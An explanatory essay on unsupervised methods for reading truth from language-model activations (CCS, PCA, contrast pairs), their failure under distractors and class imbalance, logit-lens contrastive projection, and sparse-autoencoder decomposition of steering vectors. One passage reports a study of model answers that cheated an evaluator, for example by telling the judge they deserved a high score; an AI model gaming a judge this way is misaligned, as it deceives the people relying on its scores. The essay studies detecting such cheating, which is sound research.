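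In the first experiment, Chinchilla read film reviews, each followed by a statement that the sentiment was positive or negative. PCA, k-means and CCS all identified the sentiment well. The researchers then appended "Banana" to both prompts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both prompts in the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means now separated banana pairs from shed pairs, as did many CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy. A plot of the activations still showed a split by sentiment, but it was smaller and lay within the banana and shed groups.

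The effect varied by task and model. On a task about the topics of texts, PCA and k-means still found the correct answer in Chinchilla's activations, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the random word. The instruction-tuned model was also less affected, although some of its CCS probes learned the random word too.

The second experiment used a more natural distractor than the word "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A single mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while it took several in the instruction-tuned model. In Chinchilla, the methods predicted Alice's opinion at every layer that the researchers checked.

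The experiment can't show whether the probes found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, which is that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

The third experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. Chinchilla had to choose which of two topics a text was about, after examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, when she deliberately answered wrong because of her dislike of capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the correct answer, as did all three methods on the instruction-tuned model. On T5-11B, the probes seem to have learned mainly whether a text was about a company. Alice's implicit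 opinion is the most realistic of the three distractors, and it had the weakest effect. The researchers didn't select runs by their loss, so it's unclear which answer the original CCS procedure would have returned.

### Wording and agreement

The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, with three versions of the prompt and no inserted distractor. The plain version asked whether an answer was true. The second began with an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third described a Professor Smith being given the same instruction. For Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially when using PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic for the other models, and T5-11B was mostly at chance with every prompt.

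Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. This doesn't quite follow, because the instruction may change what the model computes, so that it represents the truth of an answer more strongly when told to be careful. In that case the method would be detecting a real change in the model. Even so, someone without labels has no way to know which prompt to use.

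The context before a question can matter even more. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS usually labels questions better than chance when nothing precedes them, but usually worse than chance when they are relevant to a long conversation. Accuracy reliably below 50% means the direction still separates the answers, but with true and false swapped.

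Finally, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and PCA. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of questions. CCS and PCA always agreed more than this calculation predicts, which the researchers take as evidence that the consistency condition contributes little. But even two different methods would tend to agree more than independent errors predict if they read the same activations, because both would tend to fail on questions where the model's confidence is low. Fry and colleagues found that the two methods' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.17, which suggests that the methods are less alike than their agreement implies.

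### How the distractor survives normalisation

In the banana experiment, both prompts in a pair end in the same random word, so a probe that detects only "Banana" gives both the same score, which the consistency loss penalises. To get a low loss, the probe has to give a high score to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed", and a low score to the other two combinations. This is an exclusive or (XOR) of the answer word and the random word. With the answer word written as $a = \pm 1$ and the random word as $B = \pm 1$, the XOR is the product $aB$, up to sign.

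A linear probe can't compute this product from the two words alone. If the model has one direction for $a$ and another for $B$, the four combinations lie at the corners of a square. The two that need a high score are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The model must therefore represent $aB$ along a third direction.

Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, said that models represent XORs of arbitrary features. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, called the claim "absolutely bonkers" and set out to refute it. Marks took statements about which country a city is in, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe could read the XOR of the name and the negation from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B with almost perfect accuracy, although a model has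 no obvious reason to compute it. Marks then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the statements without negation. After this normalisation, which CCS also uses, a linear probe could no longer detect the negation but could still read the XOR.

It is unclear how general this is. A commenter who tried Amazon reviews on another model read the XOR with at most 75% accuracy. A probe that computes an ordinary "or" also gets about 75%, so this result isn't evidence of a separate XOR direction. The explanation is also disputed. Shah suggested that directions for $a$, $b$ and their XOR are useful because later layers can then read off any yes/no function of $a$ and $b$. Marks thought it more likely that the XOR is a by-product of many other features that the model computes for other purposes.

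Once the product has its own direction, the result is easy to derive. Let $T$ be $+1$ if the correct answer is the positive one and $-1$ otherwise. A statement is true if its answer word matches the correct answer, so its truth is $aT$. Suppose that an activation is a shared part $c_i$ plus

$$a\,u + B\,v + aB\,w + aT\,t$$

where $u$, $v$, $w$ and $t$ are vectors. The two sides of a pair have $a = +1$ and $a = -1$, so the difference is

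$$h_i^+ - h_i^- = 2u + 2B\,w + 2T\,t$$

The random word's own direction $v$ cancels because the word is the same on both sides. Normalisation then removes $2u$, which is the same for every pair, and leaves $2Bw$ and $2Tt$, which have the same form. Truth remains after normalisation because it is the product of the answer word and a property of the question, and the distractor remains for the same reason.

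The subtraction also makes the distractor more prominent by removing larger features. In Marks's data, negation lay along the first principal component and the name along the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. A feature this weak in the original activations can become the largest one in the pair differences.

Sometimes a product is a natural feature for a model to represent. Schouten and Bloem extended their eigenvalue method to groups of four statements about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". They found three orthogonal directions in Llama-2-7b. One tracked whether the statement was true, one whether it contained a negation, and one whether the claim would be true without the negation. The third is the XOR of the first two. All three are legitimate features of the data, so someone looking for a single consistent direction has to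 choose among them.

### The same problem in numbers

Suppose that $w$ has length 3, that $t$ has length 1, and that they are at right angles. With these as coordinates, each normalised pair difference is

$$(6B,\; 2T)$$

Let $B$ and $T$ each be $+1$ half the time, independently. The first coordinate then has a variance of 36 and the second 4. The top principal component therefore lies along the first coordinate, and classifying by it tracks $B$, which gets 50% of the questions right. Schouten and Bloem's eigenvector also lies along the first coordinate, with eigenvalues of 18 for $B$ and 2 for $T$, although someone who examined both might notice that the pairs contrast two things.

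CCS can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero along either coordinate by making the weights larger. Which coordinate it learns depends on where training starts and how it proceeds. This would explain why runs with different seeds learned different features in the experiments.

Now suppose we know which answers are correct. The mean difference between pairs with $T = +1$ and pairs with $T = -1$ is

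$$(0,\; 2) - (0,\; -2) = (0,\; 4)$$

The distractor has averaged out, although it is three times as large as the truth term in every pair. The activations are the same as before, and only the way of choosing a direction has changed.

Labels don't help as much if the distractor is correlated with the truth. If their correlation is $r$, then $B$ averages $r$ when $T = +1$ and $-r$ when $T = -1$, so the mean difference is

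$$(12r,\; 4)$$

At $r = 1/3$, which means that $B$ and $T$ match on two thirds of the questions, the confound is as large as the signal. If we use the mean difference to classify pairs, the confound takes over even earlier. Projecting a pair difference onto it gives

$$(6B)(12r) + (2T)(4) = 72rB + 8T$$

and the sign of this follows $B$ as soon as $r$ is greater than $1/9$. At that point $B$ and $T$ match on only 56% of the questions. A probe trained with labels could still use the second coordinate alone, since it separates the classes perfectly in this example. With real data, it may not be possible to separate the two features so cleanly.

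### Unequal numbers of yes and no

Normalisation also relies on about half the correct answers being yes. Suppose 90% are. The average of $T$ is then 0.8, and subtracting the averages changes the truth coordinate from $2T$ to $2(T - 0.8)$. This is 0.4 for questions whose answer is yes and −3.6 for the others. The sign is still right, but a small disturbance can push the common cases to the wrong side. The variance due to truth falls from 4 to 1.44, or to about 0.16 if 99% of the answers are yes, while an unrelated distractor keeps its full variance of 36.

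Many applications have this problem. Someone looking for rare harmful actions by an AI system, for example, will mostly have harmless examples.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested the effect using proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. The study varied the proportion of correct solutions in the training set and measured how well each method then ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as the calculation predicts. When all of them were incorrect, the two methods did as well as with a balanced set, or better. The simple model does not explain this, because normalisation should remove truth equally in both cases. Perhaps incorrect solutions differ in how clearly the model represents them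 as wrong, so some variation along the truth direction remains.

They also tried sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. They scored methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, none of the methods that learned from them scored above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on an unrelated and much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so this isn't a dependable solution either. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, attributes part of the poor performance to distractors such as answer length, which hurt the methods even on balanced data.

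### Distractors in ordinary text

Canavan and colleagues also tested distractors less contrived than bananas and sheds. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they gave each method a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem and altered one of the two, chosen at random. If the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense by less than 2. The damage thus depends on how prominent the feature is to the model, though a person reading the data might well notice the odd punctuation first.

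In another test, the distractor was already part of the data. The researchers had labels for the accuracy and political leaning of each statement in LIAR, a collection of political statements. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers mostly matched the leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was true, nearly every method still agreed more with the leaning than with the truth. The exceptions combined many principal components instead of using only the first. The same combination didn't help on a set of online comments, where most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

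This is better evidence than the Alice experiments that prominence matters in practice, since nobody planted the political leaning. It also shows that the difficulty isn't limited to CCS or contrast pairs, because the methods that failed included prompting the model with its own earlier answers as examples and training a probe with labels on easier questions. Labels help if they come from the task itself, but those are hardest to get when people can't answer the questions.

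A third test mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both. Every method that used no labels from the task stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, some of the unsupervised methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics. The method that prompts the model with its own answers classified all the liberal opinions as correct. The researchers admit that the mixture is artificial, but it illustrates a general risk. Any method that sorts statements into two groups will sort these too, and the scores don't show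 that the groups mean something other than true and false.

### Could one check every candidate?

If an unsupervised search can return the wrong feature, one response is to have it return all the candidates and then choose among them. Burns (2022) proposed this in a post about the role CCS might play in AI alignment, a year before Farquhar and colleagues' paper. Burns argued that because the method uses no human labels, its success on questions people can check is some evidence that it will also work on questions they can't.

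Burns thought that current models may represent only what a human would say, and he did not claim that CCS already separates this from a model's beliefs. His argument about more capable models rests on three hypotheses: that these models will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth, that a search can find them all, and that one of them will be whether the statement is actually true. It might be useful for a model to compute whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but not usually what Bill Gates in particular would think. The search would find one feature with low loss, then another whose answers are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If it found eight candidates, three yes/no facts would be enough to pick out one of them, which is far less supervision than a labelled dataset.

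Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. To predict text from the internet, it helps to represent what different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people believe. The beliefs of each are roughly consistent, so adding more logical requirements wouldn't eliminate them. Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar point with probabilities. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$, such as being commonly believed,

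$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the same constraint as a probe for "true". They expect that checking all the axioms of probability would rule out some alternatives but not isolate truth.

The experiments don't settle this disagreement. Burns made an exception for prompts that explicitly mention someone's opinion, as the Alice prompts do. His argument requires that few such features are active when the prompt doesn't mention them, and none of the experiments counted them. The LIAR result is a different problem for him, because the search there found political leaning, which doesn't resemble truth at all. A search would have to list features of that kind too, and there may be very many. Roger's 20 orthogonal probes don't show how many features there are, since they may all be reading the same one.

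Even a short list of candidates would leave the hard choice among them. Labels can't decide between two candidates that agree on every question people can answer. Nobody has shown whether the model's own view and a well-informed human's view would differ on questions people can check. The critics' position seems safer for now, mainly because a wrong choice would be hard to notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method used where no labels exist can fail without anyone noticing.

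### What remains of the contrast

The critique applies to methods that choose a direction because it is consistent or because the data vary most along it, and then call that direction the model's knowledge. The objection to the word "knowledge" also applies to probes trained with perfect labels. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate answers from activations that the model uses for something else or doesn't use at all. Farquhar and colleagues add that there is no established way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

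These objections don't apply to the subtraction itself. In the numerical example, $(6B, 2T)$ correctly describes how the two activations differ, and the mistake is to call its larger component truth. The banana and shed probes likewise found something real in Chinchilla's activations. Farquhar and colleagues could identify it because they had introduced it themselves and could measure it.

They conclude that existing unsupervised methods can't discover knowledge, but that contrastive activations "may still serve as a useful interpretability tool". They don't say what the tool would be for or test it in their experiments. In the discussion of Marks's experiments, Shah wrote that he likes both linear probes and contrast pairs but "would basically always use these techniques in a supervised way". Supervision is easy for many properties. To study how a model represents a friendly tone, or a request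 it will refuse, a researcher can label the inputs or observe the model's response without knowing what the model believes.

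## Building a contrast and reading the difference as words

A researcher who has chosen a contrast by hand can examine the resulting difference vector without training a probe. For example, they can use the logit lens to turn the vector into a ranked list of words, as ojorgensen did with activations averaged over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories.

### The logit lens

The output matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the model's final vector, normalised to a standard scale. The logit lens does the same to an activation from an earlier layer:

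$$z_\ell = W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell)$$

where LN is the normalisation and $z_\ell$ is the list of scores. The result is what the model would predict if all the later layers did nothing. Some of what the early layers contribute already points along the rows of $W_U$, and the lens picks up that part.

Training does not guarantee that this works. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo families of language models. In one example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's output was uninterpretable before layer 21. Even a sensible-looking readout is hard to interpret, because a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers.

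Even where the lens works, a single activation mostly gives generic words. At "was" in "The hot dog was", the middle layers of Phi-2 give "not", "more" and "made", and Tuomi got much the same list for "The cold dog was". Activations share a large mean, and these words could follow "was" in almost any sentence. Words about food rank lower. Suppose "not" scores 15 after both prompts, while "delicious" scores 9 after the first and 5 after the second. "Not" ranks higher both times, but only the score of "delicious" differs between the prompts, by 4.

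### Subtracting before projecting

Tuomi's method, contrastive projection, ranks tokens by this change:

1. Run both prompts and record the activation at one token position, at every layer.
2. Subtract one activation from the other at each layer.
3. Multiply each difference by $W_U$.
4. Read the tokens at both ends of the ranking. The most positive ones go with the first prompt and the most negative ones with the second.

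Without the normalisation, which the method skips, multiplication by a matrix is linear:

$$W_U (h_\ell^+ - h_\ell^-) = W_U h_\ell^+ - W_U h_\ell^-$$

The ranking therefore shows which tokens' scores differ most between the prompts. A token can rank at the top even if both its scores are low and the model is unlikely to produce it.

For the two dog prompts, Tuomi got these tokens from Phi-2 at the last two positions. Some are pieces of words, such as "tast" and "euth". A dash means no legible token appeared.

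| Position and end of the ranking | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", hot end | hot, molten | fried | flavor | vendor, stand |
| "dog", cold end | – | Breed | – | whine, Paw |
| "was", hot end | hot, fiery | boiled | tast | tast, charred |
| "was", cold end | – | – | euth, Paw | grooming, shudder |

The earliest layer gives only words about temperature. Words about food come next, and words about animals become clear last. Through layer 24, almost none of the top food words are among the top 20 for either prompt on its own.

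### Designing the pair

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that effects of position cancel. Tuomi gives three further rules.

Both prompts should begin with the same few words, because the first token has an unusually large activation. At layer 8 of Phi-2, its activation had a length of 941, compared with about 45 for other tokens, so even a trivial difference in the first token can dominate the result. Changing "The" to "the" in one of the dog prompts moved the highest-ranked food token at layer 20 from rank 3 to rank 12, counting from zero, and put "sold" and "more" at the top. Starting both prompts with "My grandmother said that" brought a food token to rank 0. The activation difference from this longer pair had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the difference from the short matched pair and 0.64 with the difference from the mismatched pair. By layer 24 all three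 pairs gave food words, so matching the opening words matters mainly for the middle layers.

The token at the read position should also be the same in both prompts. In one test, the prompts described reading a novel and watching a lecture, and both ended by calling the experience "extremely dull". At layer 4 the difference already gave "novels" and "literary" at one end and "seminar" and "attendees" at the other. Tuomi then changed "dull" to "boring" in the lecture prompt. The length of the difference at layer 1 rose from 3–5 to about 30, and the top tokens became suffixes such as "ers" and "ively". Clear words about the novel didn't return until layer 30. The swap hardly changes the meaning, but the early layers process the current token so heavily that changing it hides everything else.

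The last rule, if the aim is to find information that the model holds for later use, is to choose prompts after which the model predicts the same next token. For example, "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan" both lead to "is". At "Japan", the late-layer difference showed which relation the prompt was about, with "capitals" and "city" at one end and "denomination" and "devalue" at the other. One token later, at "is", the predictions differ, and the words were candidate answers, with "Tokyo, London, Paris" at one end and "yen, dollar, yuan" at the other.

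Each rule rests on one or two examples in a single model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

### Averaging the baseline

When a text has no natural opposite, one can subtract an average over other texts instead. Tuomi took the activation for "My grandmother said that the hot dog was" and subtracted the average activation over 100 English prose sentences of the same length. At layer 20 the difference still read as "not" and "made". "Delicious" appeared at layer 24 and "cooked" at layer 28. A matched pair gave food words from layer 8, because it also cancels the content its two sentences share, while the average cancels only what English prose has in common.

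Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtracted the average over general text to remove the large mean that all activations share. After this mean-centring, the average over sports stories gave "victorious", "triumph" and "cheering" at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL. The earlier forum post by ojorgensen got "swirling" and "clenched" from the same layer, so the result seems to depend a good deal on the texts. To test the effect on behaviour, Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations over worked examples of simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 15, GPT-J then answered 45.7% of questions correctly with mean-centring and 29.2% without, but mean-centring didn't help at every layer.

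A third choice is to use several matched baselines. To isolate the edible sense of "hot dog", one can subtract the activations for "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog" separately and average the differences. With $t$ for the target and $b_j$ for the baselines, this is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (t - b_j) = t - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} b_j$$

Properties that only one baseline has, such as anger, shrink in the average as the number of baselines grows, but anything specific to the target remains, including properties we didn't intend to isolate. None of these three dogs is hot, so the average still contains heat as well as food. Removing the heat would require a baseline that is hot but inedible.

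Tuomi averaged over cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs and read the result at the word "dog". The highest-ranked food token rose from rank 17 to 3 in Pythia-1.4B and from rank 60 to 20 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Phi-2, the five separate differences had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.72–0.84, which Tuomi takes as evidence of a stable food direction. Part of that similarity arises because all five differences contain the same target activation. If $t$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ were orthogonal vectors of equal length, the cosine between $t - b_1$ and $t - b_2$ would be 0.5.

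Averaging helps because a list of top tokens always contains something, even when the vector is noise. Let $f$ stand for the squared cosine between a difference and a token's row in $W_U$. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and activations of $d$ dimensions, the best match to a random vector has a value of about

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}$$

For Phi-2, this is 0.89%. At "was", "delicious" reached 1.9% by layer 24, clearly above chance. At "dog", "fried" reached only 0.6%, although it was the top token at layer 5. The logit lens favours tokens with long rows, so a token can top the list without being well aligned with the difference.

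A token's absence is just as ambiguous. Tuomi trained a linear probe to tell foods from animals and applied it to the word "dog" in both prompts. In Phi-2, Pythia and Qwen, the probe put the probability of food at 99% or more for "hot dog" and 1% or less for "cold dog". So the activations contained the distinction even in the two models where a single pair gave no legible food word at that position.

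### Tracing "hot dog" through Phi-2

Since the residual stream is a sum, one can also compute the difference in what a single component adds and multiply that by $W_U$. At layer 4, at the word "dog", the difference in the MLP's contribution had a length of 20.0, compared with 3.8 for attention, and only the MLP's contribution gave "fried". At layer 5, one attention head at "was" put 91% of its weight on "dog" in the hot dog prompt and 74% in the cold dog prompt. The head added a vector that gave "cooked" and "eaten". Tuomi infers that attention first copies "hot" to "dog", the MLP at layer 4 then combines them into a food, and the head at layer 5 passes this on to "was".

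These are observations of what the components contribute, so Tuomi checked the route with activation patching. This meant replacing activations in the run on the hot dog prompt with the matching activations from the run on the cold dog prompt, one position and layer at a time.

| Replaced | Layer | How the model goes on, in brief | Probability of a food word next |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | too spicy for a child | 0.16 |
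| "dog" | 2 | panting | 0.00 |
| "dog" | 8 | appealing to children | 0.02 |
| "dog" | 20 | too spicy for a girl | 0.13 |
| "was" | 2 | dearer than a hamburger | 0.16 |
| "was" | 12 | put in an oven | 0.06 |
| "was" | 20 | shivering | 0.00 |

Replacing the activation at "dog" has a large effect in early layers and little effect in late ones, and the reverse is true for "was". This supports the claim that the information moves from "dog" to "was". It gives less support to the role of the head at layer 5, because replacing "dog" at layer 8, after that head has acted, still removes most of the food probability. Later layers must therefore also carry information from "dog" that can override what the head passed on. Tuomi presents the patching only as a qualitative trace, partly because other components can compensate for a replaced activation.

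Another intervention shows that part of a difference can be readable as words without affecting the prediction. Tuomi built three directions from averages over other nouns: foods minus objects, pets minus objects, and hot things minus cold things. At layer 20, the difference between the dog prompts had components of 21, −20 and 15 along these directions. Tuomi then shifted the cold dog activation towards the hot dog activation along each direction and measured food's share of the total probability of food and animal words. This share rose from 0.00 to 0.03 with the shift along the food direction, to 0.01 with the shift along the pet direction, and to 0.98 with both. The shift along the temperature direction had no effect, although temperature made up a sizeable part of the difference and gave words such as "steam" and "boiling". The test used only one pair of prompts, and the directions overlap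 somewhat.

### Invented people and metaphors

Tuomi also compared prompts about real and invented people. Phi-2 completes "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" with "Tesla coil", and it credits the non-existent Ludvig von Vogelkirche with the first practical electric motor. At layer 28, the difference gave "alternating" and "electric" in the Tesla direction but only pieces of the invented name in the Vogelkirche direction. A comparison using Marie Curie likewise gave "Radiation" and "radioactive". The result held when the invented name had as many tokens as the real one.

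Mountains are a harder test because the model can be similarly confident about real and invented ones. Phi-2 gave specific heights for Mount Cook in New Zealand and for an invented Mount Silverhorn, with almost the same uncertainty about the next token (entropy 2.14 and 2.36). The activation difference produced "volcano" and "climbers" for Cook and only numbers for Silverhorn. This might help to spot fabricated answers, but Tuomi tested only a handful of names and didn't measure how often the method would flag a real but obscure person. A list without facts also doesn't prove that the model has none.

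To study metaphor, Tuomi paired literal and figurative uses of "cold", "sharp", "bright" and "heavy". One prompt described ice as cold and ended in "The temperature was", while its partner described a party's reception as cold and ended in "The atmosphere was". At layer 24, the literal end of the direction gave "Celsius" and "Fahrenheit", and the figurative end gave "tense" and "mood". The directions for the four words mostly differed. Those for "cold" and "heavy", which both described moods when used figuratively, had a cosine similarity of 0.58, but the direction for "bright" was nearly orthogonal to the others. When Tuomi added the direction for "cold" to a prompt about a sharp tone, the model continued with "below zero".

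Tuomi concludes that Phi-2 has no single feature for figurative language, at least for these four words. The evidence is weaker than it could be, because the prompts in each pair also differ in the noun just before "was". The difference between "temperature" and "atmosphere" could produce much of the contrast without any metaphor.

### The same contrast in five networks

Tuomi tested how much the particular words mean, using five versions of Pythia-410M that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The four contrasts were wonderful versus terrible films, hot versus cold metal, tomorrow versus yesterday, and French versus Japanese upbringings.

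A typical pair of top-ten token lists shared only one or two tokens. The average overlap was 0.08, counting shared tokens as a fraction of all the tokens in the two lists. Still, in all 20 combinations of network and contrast, the difference raised the scores of words chosen in advance to represent one side of the contrast above the scores of words chosen for the other side.

With this control, researchers can therefore claim that a contrast separates hot from cold in a given network if a test with chosen words or an intervention confirms it, but not that language models in general represent a hot dog as "fried" or "delicious". Tuomi recommends relying on the distinction between hot and cold and treating the tokens as illustrations.

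This advice is harder to follow when the distinction is unknown, because testing with chosen words requires a hypothesis about what to look for. The nationality contrast gave "Alger" and mostly "France" or another French-speaking place, which is informative. For the film contrast, one network gave "tail" and "tails" and another gave "capture" and "captures". Nobody would guess from these words that the prompts differed in sentiment. Larger models may be easier to read, but the comparison between random starts used only this small one.

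The published examples are the most illustrative of several hundred readings, and Tuomi judged by eye whether a word list made sense. They show that some well-designed contrasts produce word lists that make sense, but not how often a new contrast will.

### Readings by other researchers

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, had already applied the logit lens to activation differences, as Tuomi acknowledges. They studied two reasoning models, which write long solutions often interrupted by "Wait". They took 200 mathematics problems, added a request for either a "detailed" or a "concise" reasoning process, and averaged the differences at the last token. The results were clearest at layer 15 of 28 in one model and layer 22 of 36 in the other, where "detailed" and "extensive" appeared at one end and "concise" and "shorter" at the other.

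Since the prompts contained "detailed" and "concise", finding those words in the difference is weak evidence that it captures anything beyond the wording. Interventions provide better evidence. Adding the difference to the activations while the model ran made its solutions longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. Adding it also raised the probability of "but" and "however" relative to "so" and "therefore" in later layers, and of words like "Wait" in the last ones. Du and colleagues got similar effects on medical questions with one of the models. The experiments show that the direction affects how long the model reasons. Du and colleagues also compare the sequence to human self-monitoring, which goes well beyond these results.

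Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, avoided the problem of repeated words. For each of four kinds of uncertainty, they wrote twelve pairs of prompts without using any words for uncertainty. One prompt stated that a kitten weighs 9 kilograms, and its partner that it weighs 4. Instead of the plain logit lens they used a Jacobian lens, which replaces the skipped layers with their average linear effect. Leaving out rescaling, the scores for a mean difference $m_\ell$ are

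$$z = W_U \bar J_\ell\, m_\ell$$

where $\bar J_\ell$ is the average derivative of final activations with respect to those at layer $\ell$.

In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the pairs about implausible claims gave "dubious" and "suspicious" as the top two of 248,320 tokens. Pairs with an ambiguous reference gave "ambiguous" in second place, and pairs with a missing figure gave Chinese and Russian phrases for being unable to do something. As a control, Braun and colleagues decoded random vectors, which gave no interpretable words. The top token's cosine similarity was about 0.06 for the random vectors, compared with 0.09–0.12 for the real differences.

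This is good evidence that the lists aren't accidental, with two reservations. For three of the four kinds, the researchers took the activations after the model had finished reasoning about the problem. By then the model may have written that something was ambiguous or missing, and the difference could reflect those words. The random vectors are also an easy comparison, since any real activation difference may align better with the vocabulary than noise does. Differences between arbitrary prompts would have been a stricter control.

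In another experiment, the decoded words showed that the data contained a different contrast from the intended one. Braun and colleagues compared honest answers with answers that cheated to get a high score, for example by telling the judge that they deserved one. The mean differences decoded to "joke" and "fake" in one model, "ironically" and "bizarre" in another, and "grotesque" in a third. A direction rebuilt from such words ranked cheating answers above honest ones at least 90% of the time in all three models. It did worst on cheats that looked normal, such as plausible invented citations. The contrast had captured absurdity and pretence, as the words suggested, and Braun and colleagues say the direction doesn't detect an intention to cheat.

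### Decomposing a difference with a sparse autoencoder

A list of single tokens is a crude description of a vector. Some researchers train a language model to describe activations in sentences, while others look for the vector's parts with an SAE. An SAE computes

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f(h) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, the entries of $f$ say how strongly each direction in the dictionary is present, and $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation. People label the dictionary's features by looking at the texts that activate them. It seems natural to feed in a mean difference and see which labelled features come out.

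Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why passing a difference through an SAE is misleading. They built a mean difference for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from multiple-choice questions put to Gemma 2 2B. The SAE's two strongest features for this difference had values of 95.0 and 36.3. A vector of zeros produced the same top two features, with values of 89.1 and 35.9. The same happened with six other behaviours. The output mostly reflected the SAE's constant encoder bias, $b_{\text{enc}}$, rather than the difference.

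This happens because researchers train SAEs on whole activations, and a difference lacks the large part that all activations share. For the strongest feature here, ordinary activations have a large negative component along the encoder's direction. The SAE adds a large positive constant to offset it, so the feature is normally close to zero. Subtraction removes the negative component, but the SAE still adds the constant. Scaling up the difference doesn't restore the missing component.

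A second problem is that a feature's contribution to the difference can be negative. If a feature has a value of 1 on the first prompt and 5 on the second, it contributes −4, but SAE activations can't be negative, so the SAE outputs 0. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on their corrigibility prompts were stronger on the side they subtracted. A decrease in one feature can also look like an increase in another. This happened with two features that had a cosine similarity of −0.82, even though the one that seemed to increase was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

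They suggested applying the SAE to each activation first and subtracting afterwards:

$$\Delta f = f(h^+) - f(h^-)$$

The inputs are then ordinary activations, and the entries of $\Delta f$ can be negative. For seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 largest entries by magnitude were negative. The drawback is that a small difference now contains the reconstruction errors of two large activations. If the errors are independent and each has length 10, their difference has length about 14, which is large compared with a true difference of length 20.

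*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses a version of this to steer models that control robots. It averages SAE feature activations separately for episodes with each of two outcomes, subtracts one average from the other, drops features that are rare or about equally active in both groups, and converts the result back into an activation vector. The vector can be used for steering, but successful steering wouldn't show that the remaining features explain the contrast.

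*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a new SAE on the differences themselves. The researchers match each activation from one set of texts with its nearest neighbour from the other set and subtract. The new SAE has a small dictionary and no constant in the decoder, so every reconstruction is a sum of learned directions. Its coefficients still can't be negative, but this matters less because the SAE can learn a separate direction for a property that is consistently weaker in the first set. To label the directions, the researchers add each one to the model's activations and have another language model describe how the answers change.

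Decomposing a mean difference between unsafe and safe answers yielded parts related to refusing requests. Removing these parts changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way, which suggests that the plain mean difference had mixed harmful content with refusal. The directions are also reported to have consistent meanings, but this is less informative because the procedure discards directions whose effects don't match their descriptions.

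## Detecting a concept with a mean difference

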